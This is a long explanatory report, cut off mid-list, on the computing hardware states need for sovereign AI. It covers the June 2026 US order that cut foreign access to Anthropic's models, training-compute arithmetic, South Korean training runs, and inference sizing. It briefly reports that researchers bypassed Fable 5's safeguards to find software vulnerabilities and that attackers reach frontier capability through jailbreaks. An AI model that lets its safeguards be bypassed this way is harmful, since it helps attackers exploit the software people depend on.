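# Sovereign AI and computing power: what hardware it needs and when that hardware could be available

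## What sovereign AI capability means and how computing power is counted

Sovereign AI capability is the ability of a state, or of a body under its control, to train and run advanced AI models without depending on outside providers. Training is the calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. Both need large amounts of computing power ("compute"), which comes mostly from AI chips, processors built for this kind of calculation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the US and China together have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, while the EU relies on non-EU countries for more than 70% of its cloud computing (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

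### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

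According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

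The United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips since 2022, but this was the first time it had applied export controls to an AI model, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in the online journal Lawfare. The legal basis is uncertain. A user who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights (its trained parameters) or its code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of technology. That argument did little to help anyone abroad at the time. A lawsuit followed on 23 June, eleven days after the models became unavailable.

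Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order mattered so much to states without a frontier developer (a firm whose models are among the most capable in existence) because it turned a theoretical risk into a demonstrated one. It showed that an administrative order can remove a commercial model without notice, and at first it made no exception for allies. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost them too, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms. Hosting the models in a domestic data centre would therefore not have preserved access.

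Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disputes the "kill switch" reading. He holds that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, or an overreaction to one, but was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He may well be right about the motive, which matters for predicting how often such orders will recur but matters less for how exposed other countries are to them. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. One response is to negotiate better terms, which would ease the dependence without ending it. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron explored access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

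### Which capability a state wants

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "sovereign AI" as an ill-defined term, and governments use it for very different ambitions. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They propose measuring it with two fractions, the share of a nation's AI compute that is sovereign and the share of its frontier models that is. Treating sovereignty as a matter of degree seems right, but a state with very few chips would still score a perfect 1 on compute if it owned them all, so they measure national power in AI separately. For a question about hardware, it is more useful to ask what the state wants to be able to do.

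The most modest aim is to run an existing model, for which a state needs the weights and enough chips to serve its users. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for free, and a state that had such a model on its own machines in June 2026 could have kept using it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. However, the state still relies on an outside developer to train the models, and that developer may not publish the next one.

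A more demanding aim is to train a model at a past frontier level, such as that of the best system two years ago. This target is fixed, and the amount of computation needed to reach it is roughly known and falls as methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski think a determined state can always build last year's model, though its adversaries may be using a newer one.

Keeping pace with the frontier is far more expensive, and the frontier keeps advancing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

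Experts disagree on whether a state needs to keep pace. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if the gap is a few percentage points, closing it may not justify the cost, and that Europe might do better with smaller, more efficient models. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that much defensive security work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. But they still regard a trailing model as "a floor, not parity", because attackers can reach frontier capability through jailbreaks. The answer therefore depends on the use, and a state could reasonably accept an older model in its tax office but not in its cyber defence.

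### Which dependence it wants to remove

A state can have many AI chips within its borders but little control over them. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separate three levels: how much AI compute is located on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. They examined nine leading public cloud providers, which together hold about 70% of the world market.

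The researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Ownership is much more concentrated than location. According to The Decoder's account of the study, US companies ran 87 of the AI-equipped regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so US and Chinese firms ran about 95% of them. The study covers only public clouds, so it misses state supercomputers and AI developers' private clusters, and it counts a small region the same as a huge one.

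Ownership matters because a data centre can be subject to the laws of its operator's home country as well as those of the country where it is located. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) distinguishes the territorial principle, under which a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its soil, from the nationality principle, under which an operator's home government has a legal basis for regulating it abroad. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad, as Tech Policy Press explains. A government that builds its own data centre avoids relying on a foreign operator but still has to buy the chips.

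Clancy and Naugle compare buying chips to buying fighter aircraft, because a country that cannot design and build its own always relies on a foreign partner somewhere in the supply chain. The comparison holds for adding or replacing chips, but it is weaker for chips already installed. Those keep working after the seller stops deliveries, whereas a subscription to a model ends the day the provider cuts it off. Even the United States is not self-sufficient in advanced chips. Nvidia, the largest vendor, is American, but its most advanced chips have depended on factories in Taiwan, which in turn use Dutch lithography machines. Brookings (2026) finds concentrated choke points at every layer, from minerals and energy to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state maps its dependencies and diversifies its suppliers and partners.

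The June directive exposed a dependence on the model itself, which none of the Oxford levels covers. A state could do well on territory, ownership and supply and still lose access to a model whose weights a foreign company holds, so sovereign capability requires more than chips.

### Three meanings of "hardware beyond what exists"

With these distinctions in place, the claim that sovereign AI needs hardware beyond what exists can mean quite different things.

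- **Chips more powerful than any yet made.** This is a claim about technology. It cannot be true of matching a model that already exists, since somebody trained that model on the chips of its day. It could only be true of future capabilities, or of a state that insists on doing the job with very few machines.
- **More existing chips than the state holds.** Here the technology is available and the obstacles are money, electricity, the length of the queue and the exporter's permission.
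- **Chips made without foreign suppliers.** For most states these do not exist at all. What is missing is the factories, the machines inside them and the skilled staff, and the resulting chips might well be slower than those on sale today.

A government that wants an open-weight model in its ministries and does not mind whose chips run it faces only the second problem, and perhaps not even that one. A government that wants to keep pace with frontier models using chips that nobody can withhold faces both the second and the third. The sections below test the first meaning against training runs and inference measurements, the second against chip sales and national inventories, and the third against China's attempt to make its own chips.

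### Units: FLOP, H100-equivalents and utilisation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the capacity of a chip is measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means the rate per second.

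Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a short format that is faster to process but less precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses this 8-bit peak and puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as one H100-equivalent although it has much more memory, which can make it considerably better at inference.

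Real workloads never reach the hardware's peak speed because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and runs stop and restart after faults. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves.

A South Korean model shows how the units fit together. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on Nvidia H200s, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536, for about 73 days in 8-bit precision, according to the project's entry in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and its training data came to about 10 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per training token:

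6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

At peak speed, one H200 could perform about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in 73 days. The whole cluster could therefore have performed 1.3 × 10^25 at its starting size, or 1.9 × 10^25 at its final size. Dividing the useful calculation by these totals gives a utilisation of 10 to 16%. This is a rough estimate, and it depends on which peak speed is used. Against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half as high, the same run's utilisation is 21 to 31%.

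A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about fifty times larger. At the same utilisation, the Korean cluster would take ten years to complete it. A cluster fifty times the size, with about 51,000 to 77,000 chips, could finish in 73 days, provided the network between the chips kept up. Within limits, a state can therefore make up for slower chips by using more of them or running them for longer.

During inference, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to produce each token, or 6.6 × 10^10 FLOP for A.X K1. Its training run therefore used about as much computation as generating 30 trillion tokens. Training occupies one large, tightly connected cluster for weeks or months, whereas inference can run on many small groups of chips with no fast link between the groups. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and the computing power it needs grows with the number of users.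 The chips must also hold the model's weights in memory. A.X K1's weights take up 519 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so serving even one user requires at least four H200s.

### Growth per year and doubling time

Forecasts in this field quote growth sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time. For a yearly factor g, the conversion is:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log g

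At 2.5-fold growth a year, the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.398, or about nine months. The annual growth factor can be calculated from the doubling time as g = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months). Hawkins and colleagues cite a doubling every six months for the compute used in frontier training, which is fourfold growth a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over three years |
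|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months | 8-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 30 months | 16-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 22 months | 43-fold |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 20 months | 64-fold |

When a target moves, small differences in yearly growth have a large effect. Suppose a state has a tenth of the compute it needs and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. It reaches a fixed target in two and a half years. If better methods also cut the requirement threefold each year (an illustrative figure), the combined yearly gain is 7.5-fold and the wait falls to about 14 months. If the target is instead the frontier, where compute grows fourfold a year, the gap widens by a factor of 1.6 annually. After three years the state has 16 times as many chips as it started with, but it needs 41 times the compute it has, up from 10 times. Better methods do not close that gap if the leaders have them too.

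## How much computing power training takes: calculations and disclosed runs

Two formulas give a rough estimate of the hardware needed for a training run, based on the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from, the speed of the chips and the time available. Engineers use the same formulas to plan real runs, and a few developers have published enough detail to show how far off the estimates can be.

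### From model size to FLOP

A language model learns by predicting each token of its training text from the tokens before it. To make a prediction, a chip multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's parameters and adds up the results. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter.

The chip then compares the prediction with the real token and works backwards through the model's layers. At every layer it makes two more calculations, each about as large as the original one. One passes the error back to the layer before, and the other works out how to adjust the layer's own parameters. Together they add 4 FLOP, which brings the total to 6:

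training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Only active parameters count towards the computing power for training, because idle ones take up memory but need almost no calculation.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds little calculation when the training texts are short, but much more when they are tens of thousands of tokens long. The formula also leaves out repeated work. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass, which can add up to 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The formula counts only useful calculation, so this recalculation lowers the utilisation figure.

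### From FLOP to chips

Over a whole run, each chip contributes its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation and by the number of seconds. The number of chips is the total divided by that contribution:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds)

An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 32,500 chips.

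The table below extends this to runs of other sizes. Its prices are from *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), which allows $33,000 for an H100 and 30% more for the equipment around it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Adding 30% for the rest of the server, and another 30% for cooling and other overheads, brings this to about 1.2 kilowatts per chip.

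| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Electricity used | Purchase cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | about 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 2.5 GWh | $42 million |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 3.8 MW | 8.3 GWh | $140 million |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 38 MW | 83 GWh | $1.4 billion |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 380 MW | 830 GWh | $14 billion |

The H100 dates from 2022, so every row in this table assumes a chip that already exists. Newer chips would reduce the numbers. A longer schedule would too, though the model could be out of date by the time training ends.

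The purchase price overstates the cost of a single run because the chips can be used again. If the owner writes off the hardware over four years, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP accounts for about $86 million of its cost. Electricity adds about $9 million at $110 per megawatt-hour, the industrial rate that Malagon and colleagues give for Brazil. A government without chips still needs the $1.4 billion upfront to buy them, or a supplier willing to rent them out.

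Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Halving it doubles the number of chips needed, the power and the cost, and a team building its first large model cannot reliably predict it.

### A test on two Korean models

SK Telecom's engineers used this method to plan A.X K1, the sovereign model from the previous section. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), they assumed that 1,024 H200s would each sustain 384 trillion FLOP per second for 75 days, for a total of 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose the model's size and the number of training tokens to fit that budget. They took the assumed speed from another developer's published results.

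Their own cluster was much slower. In tests of the first configuration, each chip ran at only 95 trillion FLOP per second, a quarter of the planned speed. Changing how the model was divided among the chips raised this to 261 trillion. Switching to 8-bit numbers raised it to 289 trillion, and merging some of the steps raised it to 302 trillion. The network between the chips was the main obstacle to going further. Because the speed was still a fifth below plan, the engineers enlarged the cluster to 1,536 chips several days into the run.

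The 8-bit format doubles the H200's theoretical peak speed, but in this case it made training only 10.6% faster. Calculations based on the 8-bit peak can therefore be badly wrong unless they also assume much lower utilisation, so the table above uses the 16-bit peak.

The previous section put the run at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and its utilisation at 21 to 31% of the 16-bit peak. Since the cluster grew early in the run, the true utilisation must be close to the bottom of that range. Over the 73 days, each chip averaged roughly 210 trillion useful FLOP per second, well below the 302 trillion in the tests. Interruptions and the slower training on long texts at the end probably explain part of the difference, and the work the formula omits explains some more.

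At the Korean average, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 61,000 H100s instead of 32,500, and the hardware would cost $2.6 billion. A state starting from scratch should probably budget closer to these figures than to those in the table.

A second Korean run suggests that new hardware helps more than experience. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model, also with 33 billion active parameters, on 8.2 trillion tokens using 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days. The run took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 520 trillion per second for each chip, two and a half times A.X K1's rate. But the B200's peak speed is also more than twice that of the chips used for A.X K1, so utilisation rose only from about 21% to 23% of the 16-bit peak.

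This comparison slightly understates how well the engineers used the chips. They had the chips recalculate all the intermediate results, which freed enough memory for larger batches and made training faster overall. Counting the recalculation as work would put utilisation at around 31%.

Both models are examples of the fixed target, a capable model some way behind the frontier. A.X K1 scored 89.8 on a 2025 mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 88.4. On a test with long documents, A.X K1 scored 36.0 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 53.3. A.X K1's developers attribute such gaps mainly to their smaller compute budget. A.X K2 did better than A.X K1 across the board with less calculation, as a later section discusses.

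SK Telecom bought its own H200s, according to CNAS, so no cloud provider could have cut off the run, but the company still depended on Nvidia for the chips. At the H100 price in the table, 1,536 H200s would cost about $66 million.

### Could Brazil and Mexico afford it?

Malagon and colleagues ask whether a middle-income country could train a "strategically sufficient" model, meaning one good enough for education, legal reasoning, public administration and local languages but far below the frontier. They set the computing budget at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in line with DeepSeek-V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

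The paper compares two chips, the H100 and the previous-generation A100, on two schedules. It includes the A100 because a country that cannot obtain H100s might still find A100s second-hand. The chip counts below come from the paper's formula, and the costs are its published totals for hardware and electricity.

| Scenario | Chips | Published total cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | $13.9 million |
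| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.4 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $32.5–32.6 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | $19.6–19.7 million |

All four scenarios fall below the researchers' limits for a feasible project: $52 million, 50,000 imported chips and 10 megawatts of power. They took the financial limit from the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme. Only the 90-day A100 cluster, at 1.49 megawatts, clearly exceeds the 1 megawatt they regard as easy to connect in a city without new permits or equipment. They conclude that such training is affordable for both countries, that electricity adds little to the cost, and that a government short of good chips can compensate by training for longer.

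The H100 figures look far too optimistic. Malagon and colleagues assume that training will achieve 55% of the chip's 8-bit peak, or about 1,100 trillion FLOP per second. The Korean engineers, whose H200s have the same peak, reached 302 trillion in their best test and about 210 trillion on average. At that average, the 90-day run would need about 1,840 H100s and cost $79 million, well over the limit. Over 150 days, it would need 1,100 chips and cost $47 million, just under the limit.

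The published method includes a 16% import duty for Brazil and none for Mexico, yet the published totals for the two countries are almost identical, so they seem to omit the duty. With it, the cost of even the slower Brazilian run would rise to about $55 million.

They also count only hardware and electricity. A real project has to pay for staff, data, a building, experiments before the main run and further training after it. It then needs chips to serve the finished model to the public.

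Even so, the main conclusion probably holds. The $52 million limit is somewhat arbitrary, and Malagon and colleagues point out that Mexico's public telecoms programmes have received around $700 million a year. Spending $100 million or more would be a serious but possible commitment for either government, and South Korea has shown that a run of this size works in practice. The plan would not reduce dependence on foreign chips, since both countries would import all of them.

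### What Anthropic disclosed about the frontier

Developers of frontier models usually keep their training compute secret, so most figures are outsiders' guesses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably less compute. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

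Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than larger runs have. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, he expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because the experiments need so much of it.

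The disclosure covers only "most" models, so some runs may have been larger. A commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the Fable and Mythos models, which other governments lost access to in June, may well have exceeded 10^26. However, backslashN reports that the disclosed figure covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning after the initial phase, which makes it more impressive.

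Anthropic had a policy reason to publish its figures. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for their strictest rules on AI developers, and Anthropic wants to lower it to 10^25. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. He concedes that he cannot see the other developers' figures. Nobody outside Anthropic can check his, but a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to argue for a threshold that covers more of its own models.

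Outside estimates for other developers are much higher. In 2025 Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 25 times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. Calculations based on the size of data centres give even higher figures. For instance, two gigawatts of Nvidia's GB200 chips could complete about 10^28 FLOP in four months, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But a data centre's size shows only the largest run its owner could attempt. The owner may prefer to use it to answer customers' requests or run hundreds of smaller experiments.

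How much hardware a government would be advised to buy depends heavily on the benchmark. If reaching the frontier takes as much computing power as the Grok 4 estimate, a state needs about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, at a purchase cost of $7 billion. If it takes 10^28 FLOP, the state needs more than three million. At Anthropic's ceiling, it needs 32,500 chips, which cost $1.4 billion. A model that took a third of the ceiling would need fewer than 11,000, a cluster several governments could buy.

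But states could not buy the unpublished techniques that let Anthropic train its models with so little compute. A state that used 10^26 FLOP with published methods would probably end up with a weaker model, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much weaker. It might also get less out of each chip, as the Korean team did. So the figure is better evidence that existing hardware is sufficient than that any particular state could match Claude with it.

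### Why the final run understates the need

The formulas describe the run that produces the finished model, but developers use far more computing power overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development (R&D), and that the final training runs of its released models made up less than half of the R&D spending.

Developers' chip stocks support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 2% of OpenAI's stock. Much of the rest serves users, but training one such model after another would take far fewer than a million chips.

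**Experiments** take up a large part of R&D compute. Developers try out new designs and data mixtures on small models, then repeat the promising ones at larger scale, because some improvements disappear as models grow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations behind two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. However, about half of the 36 could have been developed on a machine with eight H100s. A state with modest means can therefore do useful research, although it may increasingly lack the compute for the more demanding half.

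**Reinforcement learning** comes after the initial training on text. The model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. Generating each attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, plus 6 more if the developer then trains on it. Generation tends to use chips less efficiently than training.

Kaplan's data show how much this phase can matter. He compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial phase, and by score on Anthropic's version of a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which had far more reinforcement learning, scores 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127, as 机器之心 reports. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and should be the better model by that measure, but it scores 137 to o3's 149.

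Epoch AI likewise thinks that reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, probably brings higher returns on additional compute at present. The two Korean models had comparatively little training after the initial phase; for A.X K2, this later training accounted for about 0.3 trillion of 8.5 trillion tokens. A state that planned only for the initial phase would miss one of the main sources of recent progress.

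**Generating data** now adds to the computing power needed, because developers increasingly have models write some of the training text. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so having a model of the same size write the text adds about a third to the compute needed to train on it. If a model of A.X K1's size had written 3 trillion of its 10 trillion training tokens, that would have added a tenth to the total compute. SK Telecom avoided much of this by using a smaller model. For A.X K2, it also used stronger open-weight models from other developers, a dependence that chip counts don't capture.

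**Failed and interrupted runs** are the hardest to predict. Developers save copies of the model during training, so a broken chip sets a run back hours, not months, but a bad design decision can ruin everything that comes after it. If the Korean team had kept its first configuration, which ran at 95 trillion FLOP per second, its run would have taken about three times as long as with the final one.

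How much of this extra computing a state needs depends on whether it aims to follow the frontier or keep pace with it. A follower can use the results of other developers' experiments. SK Telecom took its rules for choosing the size of A.X K1 from published research and much of the design from existing open models, and it rehearsed on a small version with 3 billion active parameters. This let it finish the whole project in about four months, more than half of which went on the main run. A state that wants to keep pace with the frontier has to run its own experiments, because the leading developers no longer publish their most valuable results.

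If the final run uses an illustrative fifth of all R&D compute, a model whose final run takes 10^26 FLOP would require 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The 32,500 chips in the table would take 450 days to do that much computation, assuming they were never idle. To finish in 90 days, the state would need more than 160,000 chips.

AI systems now use some research compute themselves to design and run experiments. Anthropic began publishing figures on this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Between 13 and 20 July, AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures cover only one week, and Anthropic expects them to change if developers agree to slow down. But a state that hoped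 to catch up by automating its research would also need chips for that work and a model good enough to do it.

### How fast the cost is growing

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing power for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

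These totals include the cost of serving paying customers, much of which a state with no commercial ambitions could avoid. Spending at smaller developers gives some idea of what remains. Epoch AI found that compute was the largest expense at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. R&D compute alone made up 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025.

The cost of the final run has also risen quickly, though estimates differ. The growth rate of 3.5-fold a year since 2020, from the previous section, implies a 43-fold increase over three years. An older Epoch AI estimate of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 implies a 14-fold increase over three years. Both rely on outsiders' estimates of how much compute each run used, and Kaplan has now cast doubt on such estimates, at least for Anthropic, so neither growth rate should be extrapolated very far.

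Judging by Anthropic's own figures, its total compute budget seems to have grown much faster than its final training runs. Its annualized spending on compute has grown almost a hundredfold since 2023, while most of its new models still take less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $95 million if the hardware is written off over four years, or 1% of what the company spends on compute in a quarter.

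A single training run costs less than headlines about AI spending suggest, which is encouraging for a state that wants one good model. But if the state wants to keep up with leading developers, the relevant figure is their total spending on compute, which is larger. The $1.4 billion that would buy the 10^26 cluster in the table would cover about 13 days of Anthropic's current compute spending.

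## How much computing power it takes to run a model for a country

A state that adopts an open-weight model avoids the cost of training but still needs hardware to run it. The amount of hardware depends on the size of the model, the number of users, and whether they chat with it or give whole tasks to agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own using software tools.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

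A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together and store intermediate results for each one in a "KV cache" so that they do not have to repeat the work. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again, along with the user's KV cache.

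Reading memory is slow compared with calculating. When a model processes a prompt (prefill), one pass through the weights covers thousands of tokens, so calculation speed is the limit. When it writes the answer (decode), each pass yields only one token per user, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an idealised case in which Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack needs about 1 millisecond to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 868 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent reading the same 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times.

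Operators get round this by serving many users at once, since one pass through the weights can produce the next token for all of them. On the GB200 rack, each extra user adds only half a millisecond to the 868. Total output rises until there are about 870 users, when calculation becomes the limit, but each user waits longer. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists two benchmark runs of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single user on B300 chips received 216 tokens per second, while 64 users sharing slightly older B200s received about 40 each, or 12 times as much in total.

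Two Nvidia chips with the same processor, the H100 and the H200, show how memory affects output. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, and 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters. The higher bandwidth accounts for only a 1.4-fold gain. The rest probably comes from the larger memory, which has room for more users' caches and so lets the chip serve more users at once.

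Groq and Cerebras avoid this limit by building memory into the processor itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives a memory bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second for Groq's design, compared with 8 for a B200. But this memory takes up a lot of space on the chip, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

### The smallest installation for one large model

Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in for what foreign governments lost in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the model's weights in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts it in the same size range as the two Anthropic models. In Moonshot's own results, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, it is level with Fable 5 on command-line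 tasks (88.3 to 88.0) and well behind on a broad exam of expert knowledge (43.5 to 53.3).

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 18 of them. The real figure is a little higher because Moonshot keeps the attention layers and several other components at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The published dimensions suggest that these components have about 55 billion parameters. If each of those parameters takes 16 bits, and the 4-bit numbers carry their usual scaling factors, the weights total about 1.56 terabytes and need 20 H100s.

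A server with eight B200s has 1.44 terabytes of memory, which Quilici and colleagues confirm is too little to hold K3. Eight B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, have 2.3 terabytes, and Hugging Face lists a Dell server of this type as compatible. Once the model is loaded, about 740 gigabytes remain for users' sessions. These need relatively little memory because only 24 of K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation. A session of 100,000 tokens should take between 1.6 and 3.2 gigabytes, depending on the precision of the cache, so the server has room for at most 230 to 460 such sessions. If every session used the full million tokens K3 accepts, the limit would be 25 to 50.

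Fitting the model in memory is easier than running it at a useful speed. Eight B300s are specified to read 64 terabytes per second, but Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 real benchmark runs of a closely related Kimi model and found an effective bandwidth of only 30% of that. At that rate, one pass through K3's weights takes about 80 milliseconds, so each user would get 12 tokens per second, well below the 35 that Epoch AI takes as the minimum people find acceptable. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, can make decoding about three times as fast, which would be just enough.

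This is presumably why Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips. At the H100 price that Malagon and colleagues used, 64 chips and the equipment around them would cost about $2.75 million, though a buyer would do better with newer, more expensive chips. Quilici and colleagues found that H100-generation chips perform poorly when serving K3 to agents, partly because Nvidia and the developers of the serving software have put little work into making K3 run well on them. A state with enough older chips to hold a new model may therefore still be unable to run it well.

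### From a ministry to a population

The number of chips for a given group of users is:

chips = users × output tokens per user per day × peak factor ÷ (86,400 × output tokens per second per chip)

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. The other inputs are much less certain:

- **Peak factor.** Suppose demand at the busiest time is three times the daily average.
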